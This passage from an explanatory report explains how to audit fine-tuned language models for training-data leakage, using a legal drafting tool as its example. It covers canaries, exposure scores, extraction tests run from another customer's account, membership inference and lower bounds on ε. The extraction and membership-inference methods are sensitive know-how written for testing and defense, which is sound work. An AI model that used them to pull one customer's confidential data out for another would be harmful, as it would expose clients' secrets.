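Noor and colleagues' results are good evidence for this view. They trained with a per-record ε of 3, 5 and 8 and recovered no planted details at any level, even those that appeared 50 times. Under the simple group bound, 50 copies at ε = 8 give a total ε of 400, which provides no meaningful formal guarantee. Membership inference also did no better than chance. Al Mamun and colleagues' poisoning attack failed whenever ε was finite.

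Part of the explanation is that the formal calculation assumes an extremely well-informed attacker. Ginart and colleagues point out that DP-SGD's accounting covers an attacker who watches the gradients throughout training, and can vastly overstate what leaks to one who sees only predictions. Firm C sees only drafts, though in federated training it would also see the intermediate models.

The evidence is weaker than a row of zeros makes it look. Noor and colleagues sampled each completion only ten times. A figure that appears in 0.1% of drafts would have about a 1% chance of turning up in ten samples, but about a 50% chance in the 693 drafts that Firm C can generate in two weeks. They had 80 details with 50 copies each and trained every model three times, which gives 240 attempts. Even if those attempts were independent, a true extraction rate of about 1.2% could have produced no successes.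 They acknowledge that their result doesn't show that extraction is impossible.

The private models may also have kept the secrets partly because they had learned little. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 47.4% at ε = 5, and VaultGemma's fell from 54.1% to 32.4%, about what guessing would give. Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate and batches of 64 records for ordinary and private training, although private training usually needs much larger batches. Better settings would probably recover some accuracy, but the models might then leak some secrets too. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) says researchers still lack a structured understanding of how much privately fine-tuned models leak in practice.

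A large ε therefore seems worth using as an extra defense if the tool still drafts well, but the provider shouldn't present it to customers as a mathematical guarantee. The evidence that it protects them comes from the attacks people have tried so far, and Noor and colleagues could not distinguish ε = 3 from ε = 8 with theirs.

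## How to test a deployed model

When ε is large, the evidence that a model protects its customers comes from failed attacks, so a provider needs to test these attacks on the deployed model. The most informative method is to plant canaries (made-up secrets) in one customer's training data and then try to extract them through another customer's account.

### A claim that a test can refute

If the drafting company tells its 40 law firms that the tool doesn't leak, nobody can test the claim unless it specifies who is asking, what they already know and how many drafts they request. For example, the company could claim that a user at another firm who knows the parties and the year, and who requests 3,000 drafts from the current version, will see the settlement amount no more often than if the tool had never trained on the agreement.

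Before the test, the company should write down its prediction and the result that would refute it. Otherwise it will be tempted to dismiss a leaked amount as a lucky guess.

### Planting some canaries and withholding others

An engineer starts by writing 120 fake settlement agreements between invented parties, each with a random settlement amount and a random nine-digit reference number. For each agreement, the engineer flips a coin to decide whether it goes into the training data or stays in a sealed file. About 60 go into the uploads of ten firms that have agreed to take part. Because the two groups differ only by chance, the model should handle them alike unless it has memorized something from the planted ones.

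The planted agreements should go through the normal upload process, so that the test also covers scrubbing, rewriting and deduplication. For this reason, one experiment in *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) passed its canaries through anonymizing software before training. Training must also use the same base model, learning rate and number of passes as production.

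In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues ran a much larger version at Google. They had an AI model write 6,000 fake emails from an energy company, mixed a random 3,000 into the Enron emails and withheld the rest. They then used LoRA to fine-tune a Gemma model with 12 billion weights.

They recommend planting canaries in the same training run that produces the final model, so that the results apply to that model. In a legal tool, however, a lawyer might then receive a clause from a fake agreement. The company could instead train a twin model for the full test and plant only a few canaries in the released one. But models trained with identical settings can memorize different records, as the hospital letters showed, so the twin is better evidence about the training method than about the released model.

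### The exposure score

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced the standard measure of how strongly a model has memorized a canary. The provider has the model score every secret that the engineer could have planted, sorts them from most to least probable, and finds the real canary's rank:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the canary)

A nine-digit reference number has a billion possible values, so its exposure can't exceed log₂(1,000,000,000), or 29.9 bits.

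| Canary's rank among a billion codes | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |

*A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) explains that exposure is typically about 1 if the model has memorized nothing. A single canary with an exposure of 3 is weak evidence of memorization, since one in eight canaries would score that high by chance. The maximum exposure depends on the kind of secret, and is about 10 bits for a settlement amount with only a thousand plausible values.

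The provider can estimate exposure by scoring a random sample of the billion codes instead of all of them, then taking −log₂ of the share that scores at least as well as the canary. A sample of 1,000 can't measure exposure much above 10 bits, so Carlini and colleagues also fitted a curve to the sampled scores to estimate higher values.

A secret can have high exposure and still be unlikely to appear in what customers see. Carlini and colleagues trained a small model on financial news plus the sentence "The random number is 281265017". The model ranked that number first among the billion possibilities, about 15 times as probable as the runner-up. But it gave the whole sentence a probability of only about one in 25,000, and the most probable first digit was 0, so greedy decoding would have missed the number. The drafting company therefore needs to measure exposure, which can reveal weak memorization,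 and also count how often the secret appears in drafts.

Google used this method on Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence. At the time, its model was trained on the emails of millions of users. Canaries that appeared once in a billion sequences had no measurable effect on the model. Those planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of 10, which is far too low for them to be extracted. A pool of 40 firms' documents is much smaller, so a single agreement has far more influence on the model.

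### Why canaries must resemble real secrets

Canaries are informative only if the model learns them the same way it learns real secrets. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated their comparison of visible and hidden codes on a model with 20 billion weights that classified bank customers' questions. Median exposure stayed below 1.2 out of a possible 13.3 after 64 appearances when the input included the code, but reached the maximum by 16 appearances when the input omitted it. If the drafting company's real training requests omit the settlement amount, the fake requests need to omit it too.

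Exposure usually fell between these extremes when the input contained the code in a form the model had to convert, such as binary. A term sheet that lists four instalments instead of the total might have a similar effect, so some canaries should take that form.

Mitchell and colleagues varied how unusual their fake emails were by changing the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often when raised. Moderately unusual emails were the easiest to reconstruct. Strings of random tokens, a common choice for canaries, were harder to memorize, particularly for small adapters. A provider that planted only random strings could therefore wrongly conclude that a small adapter was safe.

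It also matters when a canary appears in training and whether other canaries appear more often, as in Schwarzschild and colleagues' email experiment. In the banking experiment, moving eight appearances of a canary from the start of training to the end raised exposure from 3.68 to 13.29 when the learning rate was constant, but lowered it from 8.76 to 1.32 when the rate declined during training. The drafting company should spread its canaries through the training run and repeat the test with a different mix of canaries.

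### Querying from another customer's account

The engineer next opens an account for an imaginary 41st firm that has no access to anyone's files. No request from this account should contain the secret itself. Some requests should be routine, like those a lawyer at Firm B would make. Others should name the invented parties and the year, as Firm C could when asking about its opponent's settlement. The hardest tests give the model the exact text before the amount, or the whole agreement with the amount blanked out.

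The engineer sends the same requests about the withheld agreements, then sends both sets of requests to the base model. Suppose the shared model gives the right amount for 20 of 60 planted agreements and 8 of 60 withheld ones, while the base model gets 8 right in each group. Training then accounts for about 12 of the shared model's 20 correct answers about planted agreements. Mitchell and colleagues use a similar subtraction. They count the planted emails the model can finish when given all but the last ten tokens, and subtract the number of withheld emails it can finish.

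| Other possible source of the figure | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Retrieval index, conversation memory or file store | Disconnect them all and repeat the request |
| Cache | Switch it off and check the log to confirm that the model generated the draft |
| The request itself | Remove or change any clue to the figure and see whether the answer changes |
| A good guess | Compare with withheld canaries and the base model |
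| An invented figure that happens to match | Use long random codes, and count a match only for the right agreement |

The last source is a serious problem for settlement amounts. If a model picked at random from a thousand plausible amounts, it would have a 95% chance of producing the correct one at least once in 3,000 drafts. For a nine-digit reference number, the chance is about three in a million. Each fake agreement therefore contains both. A reproduced reference number is clear evidence of memorization, while the amount shows how the model handles the kind of secret that customers care about.

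Customers use the whole product, so the engineer should also test it with every store connected. Separate canaries placed only in the retrieval index would show whether the index leaks.

### How much a clean result proves

The chance that *n* independent drafts all miss a secret is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as before. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate *p* that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

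*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If none of 3,000 drafts leaks confidential information, the company can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below about 0.1%. This bound applies only to similar requests sent to the same version of the model with the same settings. The drafts also have to be independent, so sending the same request 3,000 times under greedy decoding counts as one test.

A leak rate of 0.1% is still high for a busy tool, since it would mean about 20 leaks a year in the other firms' drafts. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 drafts without a leak. It can avoid most of that work by reading the model's probabilities directly, since a single run through the right text shows whether the model gives the secret a probability of one in 100,000.

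Generating more drafts doesn't make up for having few canaries (planted secrets). If none of 60 canaries appears in the drafts, up to about 5% of similar secrets could still be extractable.

Small differences between the groups can also arise by chance. Suppose planted amounts appear in nine of 3,000 drafts and withheld ones in three. If training had no effect, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would still occur about 7% of the time.

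### A leakage report for each customer

To find out which real passages the model reproduces, a provider can adapt a method from *Training Data Leakage Analysis in Language Models* (Inan, Ramadan and colleagues, 2021), developed at Microsoft to detect leaks of individual users' data. The researchers ran a model on its own training data and checked at each position whether its most probable next token was correct. They saved every unbroken run of correct predictions and counted how many users' data contained it. Runs found in only one user's data were the most worrying.

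Some of those runs are easy to predict without having seen that user's data. To filter them out, Inan and colleagues compared the model's perplexity (PP) on each run with that of a model trained only on public data:

score = log(PP of public model / PP of tested model)

A high score means that the tested model assigns the text a much higher probability than the public model does. The highest score has been called "leakage epsilon", though it isn't the ε of a differential privacy guarantee.

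In a test on posts by 4.4 million Reddit users, a small model correctly predicted 3,757 runs of words that each appeared in only one user's posts. Many of the longest runs came from bots that had posted the same sentence up to 34,372 times. The highest score was 17.75, but it fell to 4.60 when repeated runs were excluded. A larger model based on GPT-2 predicted 333,099 single-user runs, but the raw count greatly overstates leakage because the public version of GPT-2 already predicted 115,920 of them.

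The drafting company would count firms instead of users and use the base model as the public model. Many firms would share a run that ends in "shall pay", but only Firm A would have the run that continues to "$3.8 million", so the company should flag that longer run.

The score also needs adjusting, because perplexity averages over tokens. In the earlier example, fine-tuning raised the probability of the figure's four tokens from about 0.003 to 0.76. That gives a score of about 1.4 for the figure alone, but only 0.4 when the run includes the ten tokens of boilerplate before it. Adding up the differences instead of averaging them would keep boilerplate from lowering the score of a short secret.

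This method can miss secrets that are never the model's most likely output but still appear in some drafts, and secrets that appear only when the prompt is worded differently. The full report would list every firm's most exposed secrets, so the company should show each firm only its own entries.

### From canaries to a lower bound on ε

If the provider promises differential privacy, canaries can also show whether the promise is false. The early audits trained a model many times with and without a record. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to do it once:

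1. Flip a fair coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in training.
2. Train the model and score every canary.
3. Guess that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and make no guess about the rest.
4. Count the correct guesses.

If δ is zero, each of the auditor's guesses has at most an e^ε/(1 + e^ε) probability of being correct. Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right. With 95% confidence, that upper limit is at least about 84%, which means that ε is at least 1.6. If the provider had promised ε = 1, something is wrong with its training program or its accounting. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) reports that its audits detected flawed implementations of private algorithms in this way.

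The number of guesses limits what an audit can prove. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 show only that ε is at least 3.5. This is a particular problem for a guarantee that covers whole customers, because each canary then has to be a whole fake firm. With 20 fake firms and 20 correct guesses, the audit shows only that ε is at least 1.8, and adding those firms to a pool of 40 customers would noticeably change the pool.

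*Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes another one-run method, in which the auditor prepares several versions of each canary, trains on one chosen at random and then guesses which one was used. This would suit the law firms well, because the versions could be copies of one agreement with different amounts.

The bound also depends on the quality of the attack. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that the basic canaries in earlier work led to weak attacks and therefore loose bounds. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) points out that one-run audits usually rely on simple scores, because attacks that train many comparison models would defeat the purpose of training once.

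### What audits of language models have found

Many recent audits report μ, another measure of privacy loss. It compares the attack to telling apart two bell curves whose centers are μ standard deviations apart:

μ = Φ⁻¹(share of planted canaries identified) − Φ⁻¹(share of withheld canaries wrongly flagged)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. If μ is 0, the attack is no better than guessing. An attack that identifies 75% of the planted canaries and wrongly flags 25% of the withheld ones has a μ of 1.35.

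Mitchell and colleagues trained only an adapter, but with ten copies of each canary and no privacy protection, they could perfectly separate planted from withheld canaries of the most unusual kinds. They then trained a smaller model with far too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee, and planted each canary once. Only their AI-written emails gave a μ above 1.35. Genuine Enron emails stayed below it, so the AI-written ones are better evidence about the most exposed records than about typical ones.

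They also tested what happens if a provider releases only synthetic text from the fine-tuned model. They fine-tuned a second model on 100,000 synthetic emails and looked for the original canaries in it. Membership inference was much harder than on the first model, but they could still reconstruct some canaries. A provider that trains its drafting tool on synthetic contracts should therefore test the resulting model too.

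*PrivAuditor* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was the first benchmark of how different ways of adapting a language model affect leakage. It applied seven membership inference attacks to five model families adapted in seven ways, but didn't cover training with differential privacy. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* has since covered it. The table shows that paper's AUROC results for a model with 1 billion weights fine-tuned on computer code. An AUROC of 50% is equivalent to guessing.

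| Fine-tuning | What the attacker compares the model with | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Base model | 92% | 51% | 50% |
| LoRA | Helper model trained on similar data | 100% | 74% | 52% |
| All weights | Base model | 99% | 54% | 52% |
| All weights | Helper model trained on similar data | 100% | 78% | 80% |

A provider that compared the target only with the base model might conclude that ε = 8 prevents nearly all leakage, but the stronger attack suggests otherwise. The 80% in the last row can't be leakage from a correctly trained model, however, because ε = 0.1 limits the expected AUROC to about 52.5%. Possible causes include a fault in the private training, an attack tuned on the test records, and a helper model trained on the records left out of the target's training data. Any of these could also have inflated the 78% at ε = 8. A provider can check its own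 attack by running it on a model trained on none of the canaries, where it should score about 50%.

Even a sound membership test doesn't measure how easily records can be extracted. Al Sahili and colleagues summarize a study, also led by Hayes, that applied the likelihood-ratio attack to models with up to 1 billion weights. The attack could succeed, but it had limited effectiveness when a model trained on each record only once, as is usual in original training. The records it most easily identified as training data weren't necessarily the easiest to extract. The extraction test is therefore still worth running when the membership result is weak.

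### Testing without planted canaries

If nobody planted canaries before training, an auditor can compare records known to be in the training data with records known to be outside it. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein et al., 2026) shows that this comparison easily goes wrong when the two groups also differ in other ways. If the first group contains books from before 2020 and the second books from after 2023, a program can separate them by vocabulary without querying the model.

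One recommended check is to train a classifier on the texts alone to see how well it can tell the groups apart. Such a classifier separated the Enron emails from the spam-filter collection that Hayes and colleagues had used for comparison, with an AUROC of about 98%.

In that case the groups are too different for any valid comparison, and Cebere and colleagues' corrected lower bound on leakage fell to zero. The model may still have leaked information, but comparing these two collections can't establish whether it did.

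When the groups overlap more, the auditor can correct for the difference between them. Cebere and colleagues did this for a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, using AI-written passages as the outside group. After 150 passes over the data, the uncorrected estimate of μ was 1.86, and the corrected estimates were between 0.67 and 0.76.

The test can also miss memorization if the planted and withheld agreements are too similar. For example, if a withheld agreement is an earlier draft of a planted one, the model may respond to both in the same way.

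*Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* (Rossi et al., 2025) avoids the matching problem by using random strings that already occur in training data, such as cryptographic keys and shortened web addresses. An auditor can generate any number of new strings in the same format for comparison. Document numbers in law firms' files could serve the same purpose, but only if they were generated randomly rather than issued in sequence.

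### What a customer can test alone

Firm A can plant canaries in its own upload if its contract allows this. It should use invented parties, mark the files internally so that no lawyer relies on them, and keep a dated list of planted and withheld codes. It then needs someone with a separate account, such as a cooperating firm or an outside auditor, to request the drafts. Firm A can't use its own account for this test because the tool may legitimately retrieve the codes from its files.

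If a planted nine-digit code appears in the other account, Firm A has strong evidence of a leak, though it can't tell whether the code came from the weights or from a data store. If no code appears, that is much weaker evidence that there is no leak. At 50 drafts a day, 3,000 drafts would take 60 days, during which the provider might change the model. The provider might also have filtered out the fake agreements or not yet trained on them.

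| Firm A can do alone | Firm A needs the provider for |
|---|---|
| Plant and withhold its own codes | Confirmation that the codes reached training |
| Look for them through a separate account | Tests with retrieval, memory and caches switched off |
| Show that a leak occurred | Token probabilities and exposure scores |
| Repeat the test later | Access to the base model and earlier versions |

An independent auditor working inside the provider could run the tests in the right-hand column without showing Firm A anyone else's data. The auditor should choose the canaries and keep the withheld ones secret, because a provider that knew the canaries could filter out the planted ones or train on the withheld ones. A firm that has planted no canaries may have to ask the provider what it had trained its model on, as the mathematicians in the Navier–Stokes dispute did.

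### When European regulators consider a model anonymous

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted *Opinion 28/2024* in December 2024. Under this legal standard, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract that data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Regulators decide case by case and can consider evidence such as documentation and tests against attacks, including membership inference and extraction.

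The drafting company's 3,000 clean drafts would support such a case but wouldn't settle it. The board gives no numerical threshold for "insignificant", and the drafts test only one kind of access. The provider holds the weights and can read every probability, so the exposure scores and the per-customer report are also relevant. An average over canaries could hide a high risk to one unusual person.

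The opinion covers personal data, which only partly overlaps with what the law firms need to protect. A witness's name is personal data even if it isn't confidential. A settlement between two companies may contain no personal data, so a model could count as anonymous and still reveal the $3.8 million.

### When to test again

The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the weights, including after a customer joins or withdraws. Later fine-tuning can make old secrets extractable again, so the new test should include canaries from earlier rounds as well as new ones. Before reusing old canaries, the company should check whether requests from previous tests entered the training data through the chat logs.

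Some changes to training, such as a different learning-rate schedule or a new way of turning agreements into training pairs, call for a new test even if the documents stay the same. Changes to retrieval, caching or sampling affect what customers see without changing the weights, so they require a new test of the whole product. When researchers publish a stronger attack, the company can run it on the current model with the existing canaries, without retraining.
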